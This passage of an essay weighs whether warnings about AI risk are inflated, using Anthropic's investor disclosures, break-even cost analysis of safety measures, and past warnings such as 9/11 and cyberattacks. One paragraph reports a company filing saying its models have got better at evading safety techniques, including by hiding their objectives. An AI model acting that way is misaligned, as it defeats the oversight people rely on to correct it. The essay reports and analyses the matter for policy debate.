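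Staying at an AI company is weak evidence of whether someone believes their own warnings, because a person who privately thought AI was safe would stay, and so might a person who feared that a more careless company would develop advanced AI first. Sacrifices smaller than quitting are better evidence. Anthropic has made some, such as delaying its next model, but they are modest for a company whose CEO puts the chance of disaster at 10–25%.

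### Whether the message changes with the audience

A speaker who predicts catastrophe to politicians and promises safety to investors is probably misleading one of them. Readers can check what Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus of October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

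Anthropic tells investors much the same thing as it tells politicians. This is only limited evidence that it believes its own warnings, because companies must disclose risks before they sell shares. Leaving out a real danger could lead to a lawsuit, while listing an unlikely one has almost no downside. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The longer risk section could reflect either real fear or legal caution.

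Anthropic has even used the danger in advertising to the general public. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a July 2026 commercial about asking "hard questions" implied AI could kill everyone. The ad makes the company's message more consistent across audiences, but also makes it harder to insist that the danger is never part of the marketing. Coxon wrote that the fear is "not a marketing stunt", and he may be right about what people at the company believe, but a company can advertise a fear that its staff sincerely hold.

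Advocates can change their emphasis for different listeners without changing their claim. A doctor may discuss heart disease with a patient in terms of playing with grandchildren, and with a colleague in terms of arteries, without misleading either. Advocates' advice to one another about messaging shows how they think about this. In January 2014, Steinhardt told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, how he would interest other researchers in AI safety (MIRI, 2014). He would point to bad outcomes from badly engineered systems, note that people rely more and more on autonomous ones, and present the problem as avoiding unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, but said that some people weren't excited about it.

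This is nearly the opposite of Rumsfeld's memo, because Steinhardt recommended a duller message than extinction. He also seems to have believed that message, since he was sceptical of Yudkowsky's more dramatic scenarios. Yudkowsky was describing how politics worked, not proposing a campaign, when he remarked in the Open Philanthropy transcript that well-known AI scientists might get $100 million from politicians by telling them that AI was needed against terrorists. He doubted that anyone could explain the safety problem to politicians in the same way.

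These conversations are more than a decade old and mostly concern how to persuade academics, so they can't show how campaigners write for voters today. A fairer test would be to find the messaging guides that advocacy groups now give their staff and check them for instructions to state a higher probability than the group believes.

### How sincere people exaggerate

The available evidence suggests that most prominent people who warn about AI believe what they say. They could still be honestly mistaken, since sincere people can exaggerate a great deal when they mostly talk to one another.

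Suppose a new employee at a safety organisation thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and then hears an argument good enough to double the odds. The estimate should rise to about 18%. If the employee hears the same argument from five colleagues and counts each one as separate evidence, the odds double five times and the estimate reaches 78%, even though nobody has lied. Sceptics who mostly talk to other sceptics can make the same mistake.

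Groups can make this worse by accepting only people who agree with them as competent, because their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. In the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge people's ability to work on AI safety by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious. Yudkowsky said he could see how it would look that way from the outside, but it didn't look that way to him. Amodei saw "circularity" in arguing about Yudkowsky's special skill using only examples from AI safety, and asked for an example from another field.

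Motives can also affect what people sincerely believe. *Democratic Alarmism* notes that leaders may convince themselves that they are protecting the public when they are really protecting their own power. Funding and status could similarly shape the beliefs of an advocate who has no conscious plan to mislead.

A belief that its rivals are reckless, though, is probably more convenient for an AI company than a belief that AI is dangerous, because it makes building the dangerous technology first seem responsible. Mills reports Coxon's view that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, so he was not simply attacking his former employer. If people at Anthropic are exaggerating a threat because it suits them, it is more likely to be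 the threat from competitors than the threat from AI.

Looking for liars is therefore unlikely to be the best use of time for critics of the three claims. Yudkowsky appears to believe claim B, that superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone. If he is wrong, the way to correct him is to answer his argument. Too many people signed claim A, the extinction statement, for a single judgment about sincerity to cover them all, and nothing here suggests that they generally disbelieved it. Amodei's call for a slowdown, claim C, is consistent with what the adviser he hired proposed inside OpenAI in 2017, but people who don't share Amodei's beliefs about competitors need to check them.

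### Whether raising the alarm can be justified

Rosenberg thinks leaders should never knowingly inflate a threat, but may emphasise one they sincerely consider massive. Even then, they can lose control of the message. After Truman warned of worldwide communism, Republicans used his logic to demand more aid for the Nationalists in China's civil war. Truman approved the aid in 1948 to protect his plans for Europe, although he had said it would be "pouring money down a rat hole".

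AI safety advocates face a similar danger, because a government persuaded that AI will soon be immensely powerful may decide to build it before China does. Frightening messages can also make people give up if the problem seems too big. Rosenberg finds that this is partly why decades of such messages about climate change have not produced laws to match. A warning that everyone will almost certainly die could easily have the same effect.

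Some philosophers and political theorists nevertheless defend a degree of exaggeration. Sunstein argues that people often underreact to serious but distant risks, and that a government may use dramatic images to counter companies that play those risks down. Martha Nussbaum would let a politician call a hurricane a "monster storm" to get people to leave. Anthony Giddens adds that successful scaremongering can look unnecessary afterwards. Governments warned loudly about AIDS, and when the epidemic in rich countries stayed smaller than they had feared, people accused them of exaggerating.

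The main objection to deliberate exaggeration is that people can't govern themselves if their leaders feed them false information. Fear for one's life also crowds out every other concern. *Democratic Alarmism* accepts both points but argues that citizens could consent in advance. Knowing about a particular deception would spoil its effect, so a randomly chosen panel could agree to it on everyone's behalf. Experts would brief the panel on a threat, and its members would decide how much exaggeration was acceptable and keep the details secret until the danger had passed. Other panels could meet regularly to write general rules.

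The paper's best example of a successful panel is a citizens' assembly on urban planning in Vancouver. More than 91% of its members, and 56% of the wider community, were satisfied with how the city used its recommendations. But that assembly was not helping to deceive anyone. If people knew a panel could authorise exaggeration, they would have reason to discount every official warning, including accurate ones.

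The idea fits AI especially poorly. Experts disagree so widely about the risk that a panel would have no agreed figure to measure an exaggeration against. Voters also can't remove Yudkowsky or Amodei for misleading them, as they can a president. Nobody has given AI advocates permission to exaggerate, so the honest course is to emphasise what they believe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can describe extinction as vividly as they like, as long as they also state that figure.

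## Whether the proposed measures are in proportion to the risk

A measure can be sensible even if the warning behind it is exaggerated, just as a smoke alarm may be worth buying from a salesman who overstates the risk of fire. Accurate warnings can also lead to wasteful measures, so people have to judge a proposal by comparing its burdens with how much risk it removes.

The political scientist John Mueller, who doubts that leaders can frighten people at will, and the engineer Mark Stewart worked out a simple way to judge whether security measures are in proportion to the risk. They applied it to American counterterrorism spending in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011).

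### Break-even analysis

In Mueller and Stewart's test, a measure pays for itself if

p × L × r ≥ C

where p is the yearly chance of the disaster without the measure, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C is the measure's yearly cost. Suppose a warehouse has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a fire that would do $10 million of damage. Sprinklers that remove half the risk are worth 0.01 × $10 million × 0.5, or $50,000 a year, so they are a good buy at $20,000 a year and a bad one at $80,000.

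Often nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Break-even analysis starts with the cost of a measure and calculates how likely the disaster must be, or how much the measure must reduce the risk, for the measure to be worth its cost. People can then judge whether that figure is believable.

By 2009, American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before September 11. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older measures and a more watchful public removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. On those assumptions, the new spending would break even only if there would otherwise have been 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, each doing $100 million of damage.

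Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, raised the share removed by the new spending to 50% and considered larger attacks.

| Kind of attack | Loss per attack | How often it would have to happen without any protection |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 times a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 times a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | Three times every four years |
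| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | About once every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | About once every 33 years |

In the twelve years after September 11, 54 cases of Islamist terrorism came to light in the United States, and the terrorists killed 19 people. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in security spending had been too large. Their conclusion is more convincing because their assumptions favoured the spending. Nobody had measured how much it reduced the risk, so they chose a generous value, and they left out costs such as time lost in airport queues.

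Some of the spending was much more cost-effective. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by stopping one attack like September 11 every 60 years. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart thought they barely reduced the risk.

### Fear, deterrence and very large attacks

Fear can justify a security measure only if the measure reduces it. Some object that terrorism frightens people more than car crashes do, and that this fear is itself a harm, but the extra security spending doesn't seem to have calmed people. According to the Cato Institute, more than $1 trillion of extra domestic security left Americans feeling no safer. Some attacks also cause no widespread fear, as when a gunman killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, in 2009.

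Security may also have deterred attackers who never appear in the record. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined attacker who finds a military base too well guarded can choose an easier target. They also point out that there were few plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new measures were working. Officials sometimes claimed to have foiled plots in secret, but when Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked for even a general description, she received none.

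The objection about rare, very large attacks is harder to answer. Suppose that, without protection, terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb at Grand Central once every 33 years on average, which is just often enough to justify the spending. There would still be about a 70% chance of no such attack in any 12-year period, so 12 years without one is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. Mueller and Stewart answer that people who worry about nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it, not on guarding buildings. This is good advice about how to spend the money, but it doesn't establish how likely the attack is. The problem is worse for AI because there is no record of AI catastrophes.

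### The test applied to AI

American regulators value a saved life at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the American economy produces in a year.

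A programme that cost $1 billion a year would therefore break even if it cut the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. A slowdown that cost $300 billion a year, or about 1% of the economy, would have to cut that chance by about 1 in 11,000 to break even. Both costs are only illustrations.

How demanding this is depends on the initial size of the risk. The table spreads four of the earlier estimates evenly over the years they cover, with an assumed period of a century for LeCun and for AI researchers.

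| Estimate of the risk | Yearly risk | Share of it that $1 billion a year must remove | Share that $300 billion a year must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, below 0.01% | Below 1 in 1 million | More than 29% | More than all of it |
| Median superforecaster, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.6% | More than all of it |
| Median AI researcher, 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.06% | 18% |
| Hubinger, 10% within a decade | 1 in 100 | 0.003% | 0.9% |

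Cheap measures pass the proportionality test almost automatically, so passing it is only a weak reason to adopt one. A $1 billion programme needs to remove less than 1% of the risk, unless the risk is about as low as LeCun or Thorstad believes. Thorstad put it at one in five million by 2070, and on that figure removing the risk entirely would be worth only about $14 million a year.

The test is more useful for expensive measures. A person who agrees with the superforecasters should reject the $300 billion slowdown even if it would make AI perfectly safe, at least if only American lives count. A person who agrees with the median AI researcher should support it only if it would remove about a fifth or more of the risk.

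AI also looks worse than terrorism when compared with everyday risks. Mueller and Stewart use a convention that a danger starts to become unacceptable when it kills one person in 100,000 each year. Terrorism would have to kill about 35 times as many Americans as it does to reach that threshold, but even the superforecasters' estimate for AI, 1 in 20,000, is five times that threshold. The Cato Institute puts the yearly chance of death in a car crash at 1 in 8,200 and of drowning in a bathtub at 1 in 950,000. The AI figure, however, is a forecast, while the others are based on recorded deaths.

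The botnet Amodei fears in claim C, his call for a slowdown, needs a separate calculation because the loss would be far smaller. If the botnet would do $300 billion of damage, a slowdown costing $300 billion a year would have to prevent one such botnet every year to break even. At the same rate, each 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's plan would cost roughly $50–75 billion and would have to cut the chance of the botnet by 16 to 25 percentage points. The botnet alone can justify monitoring and better security, but the case for a long slowdown also depends on the danger to human life.

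### How much risk a measure removes

Surveys and forecasting tournaments provide rough estimates of p, but nobody has comparable evidence about r, the share of the risk that an AI safety measure would remove.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI company that moves computing power to safety research. When the company diverted the computing power from customers and did so early, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk was lower. Reductions that large would be enough to justify very large costs. But the result depends on an assumption about how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

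In the model, taking computing power only from customers came within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut research on new capabilities. If that is right, companies could get most of the benefit without slowing down much, although their customers would get worse service.

For audits, r depends on whether the auditors find a fault and whether anyone acts on it. If auditors find half of the dangerous faults and companies fix half of those, the audits remove only a quarter of the risk from such faults.

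Mueller and Stewart could safely assume a high value for r because they were arguing against the spending. An advocate of an expensive AI measure should assume a low value, and a critic should assume a high one.

### What economists think the spending should be

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Their calculation goes like this:

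1. The chance that one of these dangers will kill at least 5 billion people in the next decade is about 1.85%, and the package would cut it by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, this would save about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At a cautious $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
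4. Future benefits count for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, which is still well above the cost.

Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point figure by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one, and saying that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. One in 1,000 is 0.1%, so this only restates the assumption. But the package would break even at about 0.06 points, so the 0.1-point figure could be somewhat too high without changing the result.

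Their calculation also provides little evidence about AI, which gets at most $10 billion of the money. Most of it would go to defences against pandemics, where the evidence is much better. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Those defences could therefore be worth buying even if the worst case never happens.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) recommends spending far more. Jones starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year.

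In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was zero in about a third of them because the risk was small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

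These recommendations, from a draft dated March 2025, seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and, in the main example, cut the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, would return only about 40 cents each. The model appears to count ten years of spending as one year's cost. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the main example would be zero, unless the risk were at least about 2.5% or the money were more than twice as effective.

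Jones is right that people should be willing to pay a great deal to remove a 1% risk of death. But how much they should spend depends on how much risk the money removes, which Jones had to guess. The guess may also be too low for small budgets, because the first $1 billion can go to the most promising projects. It implies that $1 billion would cut the risk by only about 1 in 8 million, too little to break even.

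Actual spending is far smaller. The grants listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The list excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety work. The $1.8 billion is about a fortieth of the yearly increase in homeland security spending that Mueller and Stewart studied, and it would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 1.9 million. This funding may not last. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that many of the donors' fortunes depend on the value of AI companies.

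### What delay would cost

A slowdown would also postpone whatever good AI would do. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate how much risk of immediate extinction a society should accept in return for an economy that grows by 30% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. On the assumption they consider most realistic, the society should accept a risk of at most 0.28%. (The paper's text has 0.0028%, but the table behind it has 0.28%.) If extra wealth loses its value more slowly, the answer can be 45%, and if it does so faster, about 1 in 87,000. Because the answer varies so much with this assumption, the calculation can't settle whether to build advanced AI.

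Growiec and Prettner also compare building such AI with never building it, whereas a slowdown would mean building it later. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, which summarizes and extends earlier work by Jones, adds the option of a pause for safety research. It also allows for growth from sources other than advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

Delay could also lead to deaths. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would lead to medicines that prevent a tenth of those deaths, a pause that delayed the medicines by a year would result in 300,000 more deaths. To make up for them, the pause would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 1,100. That is ten times the reduction needed to justify the $300 billion slowdown, and calculating it doesn't require putting a dollar value on a life. The required reduction would be smaller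 if it were based on years of life, because many of the people saved would be old.

### When a measure creates its own risk

Safety measures can themselves cause deaths. Longer airport security queues led some people to drive instead of fly, and Mueller and Stewart cite a study estimating that this caused at least 500 extra road deaths a year in the United States. By comparison, Muslim extremists killed about 200 to 300 people a year worldwide, outside war zones, in the years after September 11.

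The value of r therefore has to include any risk that a measure adds. Suppose that an American pause would remove 10% of the danger from AI but add back 4% by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead, for a net reduction of 6%. If it added back 12%, the pause would be harmful even if it cost nothing. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety, which is a reason to expect some competitors to ignore a pause. Gan notes that slower research gives safety work more time to catch up, but also exposes people for longer to the risks of each generation of AI.

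### When the loss is enormous

If the loss is large enough, almost any measure can seem worthwhile. Reducing the risk by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion a year even if only living Americans are counted, and an advocate can claim that nearly any measure would reduce it by that much. Shulman and Thornley think that if governments also counted everyone who might ever live, they would cut pensions and medical care to pay for things like underground colonies, and that voters would never accept this. They recommend basing policy on what people alive today would pay to reduce their own risk.

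A measure can pass the break-even test easily and still be a poor use of money, so comparing it with other uses of the same money is a further safeguard. Mueller and Stewart cite a group of experts who estimated that $2 billion spent on vaccines and nutrition in poor countries could save more than 1.5 million lives. A $2 billion AI programme would break even by saving 200 American lives on average. To save as many lives as the vaccines and nutrition, it would have to cut the chance of all 8 billion people dying by about 1 in 5,300.

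The estimates of p are also uncertain, but people don't need to agree on p before adopting a measure that would pass on nearly every informed estimate. They need to agree much more closely before adopting one that passes on Hubinger's estimate but fails on the superforecasters'.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the main proposals by how much each must reduce the risk to justify its cost. The figure for audits is based on ten companies at $10 million each. The figure for licensing is a guess, since most of the cost would come from delays. The figure for a pause counts the 300,000 lost lives at $10 million each.

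| Measure | Illustrative yearly cost | Cut in yearly risk needed to break even | Share of the risk, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | $100 million | 1 in 34 million | 0.003% |
| Research funding | $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.03% |
| Licensing | $30 billion | 1 in 110,000 | 0.9% |
| Slowdown | $300 billion | 1 in 11,000 | 9% |
| Pause that also delays new medicines | $3 trillion | 1 in 1,100 | 88% |

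To be proportionate, a pause would have to reduce risk more than the other measures, and it might do so, especially if safety research needs several more years to succeed. Claim A, the extinction statement, is only that AI risk should be a priority, and on most informed estimates of that risk, audits and research funding would be a proportionate response.

If claim B is right and someone would otherwise build superintelligence within ten years, the yearly risk is close to 10%. Even the $3 trillion pause would then justify its cost by removing less than 1% of that risk. Yudkowsky and a superforecaster could therefore agree on every cost in the table and still disagree completely about a pause. Yudkowsky would also have to show that enforcing the pause with airstrikes would not add more risk than it removed.

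Governments have an option between a pause and doing nothing. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for developing the tools to slow AI research. Developing them would cost far less than slowing the research, and governments could pay for them now and decide later, with better evidence about both p and r, whether to use them.

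## Warnings that were wrongly dismissed as exaggeration

People who use the markers of threat inflation to reject false alarms will sometimes reject a true warning too. How often this happens depends on how many true warnings show the same markers, and nobody can find that out by studying only false alarms.

### Terrorism before September 2001

On 10 July 2001 the *New York Times* published an article by Larry Johnson, a former CIA officer who had helped run the State Department's counterterrorism office. Johnson wrote that Americans were "bedeviled by fantasies about terrorism", a line he quotes in *The Myth of Terrorism, Part Deux* (2006). As evidence, he pointed out that terrorism in 2000 was concentrated in Colombia, with 186 incidents, and India, with 63 (PJ Media, *A cautionary tale on studies supposedly showing a declining terror threat*, 2012). National Review quotes him as blaming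 the fear on news channels that wanted drama, pundits who repeated myths, and politicians who used the threat to justify more spending.

This was a typical charge of threat inflation, with figures and a plausible account of who gained from the exaggeration. Others made it too. In April 2001, FEE's *Overreacting to Terrorism* had described domestic terrorism as a "small and declining threat".

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. The next day, Johnson told Frontline's *Hunting bin Laden* that if early estimates of 14,000 deaths were right, the attack had killed more people than all international terrorism since 1968. He also said that not even Tom Clancy had imagined anything so terrible, but a 1994 Clancy novel ends with a pilot crashing an airliner into the Capitol.

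Johnson's figures tallied incidents, so a bombed oil pipeline in Colombia counted as much as a massacre. Counting deaths would not have helped much, because according to *False Alarms* (Mueller, 2002), fewer than 20 terrorist attacks in the previous century had killed as many as 100 people, and none had killed more than 400. Past averages are a poor guide when a single event can exceed all earlier ones combined.

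Johnson had named Osama bin Laden as a main terrorist threat in 1998 and 2000, so he knew the source of the danger but underestimated its size. He still stood by the article in 2006 because he thought terrorism could not compare with the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

Officials who saw the secret evidence were more worried. In May 2001 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wrote to Condoleezza Rice that when attacks came, "as they likely will", officials would wonder what more they could have done. But he thought the targets would probably be Israeli. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes the threat reports as "frequent but fragmentary", and most of the reports that summer pointed to attacks abroad. Paul Wolfowitz, at the Pentagon, wondered whether bin Laden was only testing how Americans would react.

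The 9/11 Commission (2004) notes that al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the September 11 attacks, and that the government put far less effort into stopping it than into containing Serbia in the 1990s. It also found that domestic agencies "never mobilized" and that nobody warned the public. Better preparation might not have stopped the hijackers, but underestimating the danger left little chance of stopping them.

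### Four more missed warnings

**Soviet biological weapons.** In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory working on banned weapons, while the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the CIA on the outbreak, found the Soviet explanation plausible. He had reason to distrust American accusations, because in 1981 the United States had accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison called "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia, and he and others found that the supposed poison was probably bee droppings.

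In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson's own team then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Defectors had meanwhile described a huge secret weapons programme. Doubts about Sverdlovsk had helped the Soviet government deny that programme for more than a decade.

In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush warned that people who thought Iraq was years away from a nuclear bomb might be badly wrong. Critics suspected that he was looking for a popular reason to go to war, and international inspectors had found nothing amiss. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium and a crash plan to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that was supposed to be under international safeguards.

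Experts were roughly right about how long Iraq would need to enrich its own uranium, but they missed the scale of the effort and a shortcut. The 1991 Gulf War ended the programme, so the error did little immediate harm, but it later helped Rumsfeld dismiss the correct estimates of 2002.

**Covid.** On 28 February 2020, Sunstein wrote in a Bloomberg column that many people were more scared of the new coronavirus than they had any reason to be. He attributed this to probability neglect, an idea he had developed. The United States had confirmed only a few dozen cases, so the risk to most Americans was low then, but the virus was spreading exponentially. Sunstein changed his view within a month. Researchers at Columbia University later estimated that starting social distancing a week earlier would have prevented more than 30,000 American deaths by early May.

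From late 2021, American and British officials warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. French military intelligence thought Russia would lose too much by conquering the country, which resembles the mirror-imaging that Team B complained of in 1976. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Western leaders not to spread panic, and later said that publicising the warnings would have cost Ukraine's economy $7 billion a month. The reporter Matt Lee said "I remember WMDs in Iraq" when an American spokesman refused to show him evidence of a Russian plot.

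Lee was right to ask for evidence, but the Iraq precedent was a weak reason to doubt an invasion, because commercial satellites showed more than 100,000 Russian troops near the border. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. It is hard to say how many lives earlier preparation would have saved. Zelensky argued that civilians leaving en masse beforehand would have helped Russia take the country.

People who had underestimated Iraq in 1990 overcorrected by overestimating it in 2002, and people who remembered that mistake then doubted the warning about Ukraine.

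### True warnings that showed the markers

All five warnings had at least one feature that could have counted against them, and all five were wrong about something.

| True warning | Sign of inflation it showed | What the people giving it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda, 2001 | Reports of possible attacks almost everywhere | Most reports pointed to targets abroad |
| Soviet biological weapons | A double standard, since officials also accepted weak evidence for yellow rain | Yellow rain was probably harmless |
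| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1990 | A darker view than most experts held | Iraq was still years from enriching enough uranium |
| Covid, January 2020 | Possibilistic reasoning | The virus did not threaten everything |
| Invasion of Ukraine | A forecast that most European governments doubted | American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days |

Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb issued the early Covid warning in the table. They called for travel limits without estimating how likely a disaster was, and wrote that failing to act would "eventually cost everything". A critic could fairly have called this exaggerated, but a government that ignored the warning for that reason would have lost valuable time.

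Kaufmann's marker about the range of claims that experts consider plausible would have counted against the warnings about Iraq and Ukraine. Informed people can underestimate a danger as a group, just as they overestimated the Soviet missile force.

### The charge of cyber threat inflation

The closest precedent for the dispute over AI is an argument about computer security. In 2010 Richard Clarke, whose warnings about al-Qaeda had come true, published the bestseller *Cyber War* with Robert Knake. They described an attack that could black out the whole country, derail trains, release chlorine gas and kill several thousand Americans. They wrote that one of several states could do this "today, in fifteen minutes".

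Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, accused Clarke, members of Congress and a Washington commission of inflating the threat. They used Thrall and Cramer's definition and compared the campaign with the case for invading Iraq. They granted that criminals and hostile states posed "real and pressing" risks online, but they found little public evidence for a catastrophe:

- Most of the attacks that Clarke and Knake could document had only flooded websites with traffic until they stopped working. This takes little skill and does not show that anyone can derail a train.
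- Clarke and Knake suggested that malicious software had contributed to a 2003 blackout in North America and that hackers had caused one in Brazil in 2007. Investigators blamed overgrown trees, among other things, for the first, and soot on insulators for the second.
- They said China had laced American infrastructure with "logic bombs", programs that someone can trigger later to cause damage. Brito and Watkins called this speculation.
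- They explained the lack of worse attacks by saying that Russia was probably saving its best weapons. Team B had explained the missing submarine-detection system in much the same way.

Brito and Watkins also examined who gained. Defence contractors were opening cybersecurity divisions, and communities in 18 states competed to host the military's new Cyber Command. One city in Louisiana began building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat.

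The one attack they took seriously was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and outsiders could inspect its code. However, they called it "simply one data point", which showed that such weapons were possible but not how likely anyone was to use them on a power grid.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a reply, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, on its blog, Freedom to Tinker. The reply concedes that Clarke's book was somewhat hysterical and that contractors were chasing money, but argues that neither fact disproves the danger, which researchers had discussed long before the contractors arrived. It also argues that although excessive secrecy made the danger hard to demonstrate, a government can act without such proof, just as it funds a CIA without an accurate count of foreign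 spies.

The reply's weakest argument is that the 2003 blackout showed what an attacker could do, because anything that can happen by accident can also happen on purpose. This shows only that such an attack is possible.

In *Cyber Threat or Cyber Threat Inflation?*, Mok (2017) concluded that the truth lay between the two possibilities in the title. He cited a study of attacks from 2001 to 2011, which found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had fought online, mostly with mild effects. He also reported that the number of companies lobbying Congress on cybersecurity had grown from four in 2006 to about 1,500.

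### How the cyber claims turned out

In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controls of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which might have released toxic gas if it had not shut itself down. The same year NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did roughly $10 billion of damage.

The logic bomb claim gained some support in 2024, when American agencies announced that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon was inside the networks of many critical infrastructure organisations. Some of the intrusions had gone undetected for more than five years, according to OODA Loop's *US Says China's Volt Typhoon Hackers 'Pre-Positioning' for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The agencies' advisory, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) also published, states with "high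 confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt services and not merely spying. Such access is not the same as a planted bomb, and intrusions from about 2019 can't prove what Clarke and Knake wrote in 2010. But their suspicion about China's intentions now looks much more reasonable than it did then.

Attackers have since tried to do real damage. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, they hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) compares the attacks to arson. The farms kept generating electricity, and security software at the heating plant blocked the destructive program. In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also targeted a second plant.

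The 2026 war between the United States and Iran has been a better test of the doomsday scenario, because Clarke and Knake had named Iran among the countries ahead of America in a "cyber war gap". In July an attack affected technology at more than 30 Minnesota water systems, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). Investigators thought Iran was probably responsible. SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026) quotes a report that there was no sign the water had become unsafe. The same month, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days, with no noticeable effect on the national supply, according to Zorz's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The test is only partial, because Iran has weaker cyber capabilities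 than China or Russia.

Recent alarms about cyberattacks call for caution, because both blackouts that Clarke and Knake cited turned out to have other causes. In November 2026 a run of failures hit American banks, air traffic and a Microsoft service. Skinner (2026) reports in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* that officials found no evidence of malice. Later that month, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026) relayed a newspaper story that gave no confirmed culprit or method. The story should not count as evidence for either side until someone confirms it.

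| Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Clarke and Knake:** hackers can black out a power grid | Right, but the confirmed blackouts were regional and lasted hours |
| **Clarke and Knake:** malware or hackers played a part in the 2003 and 2007 blackouts | Wrong |
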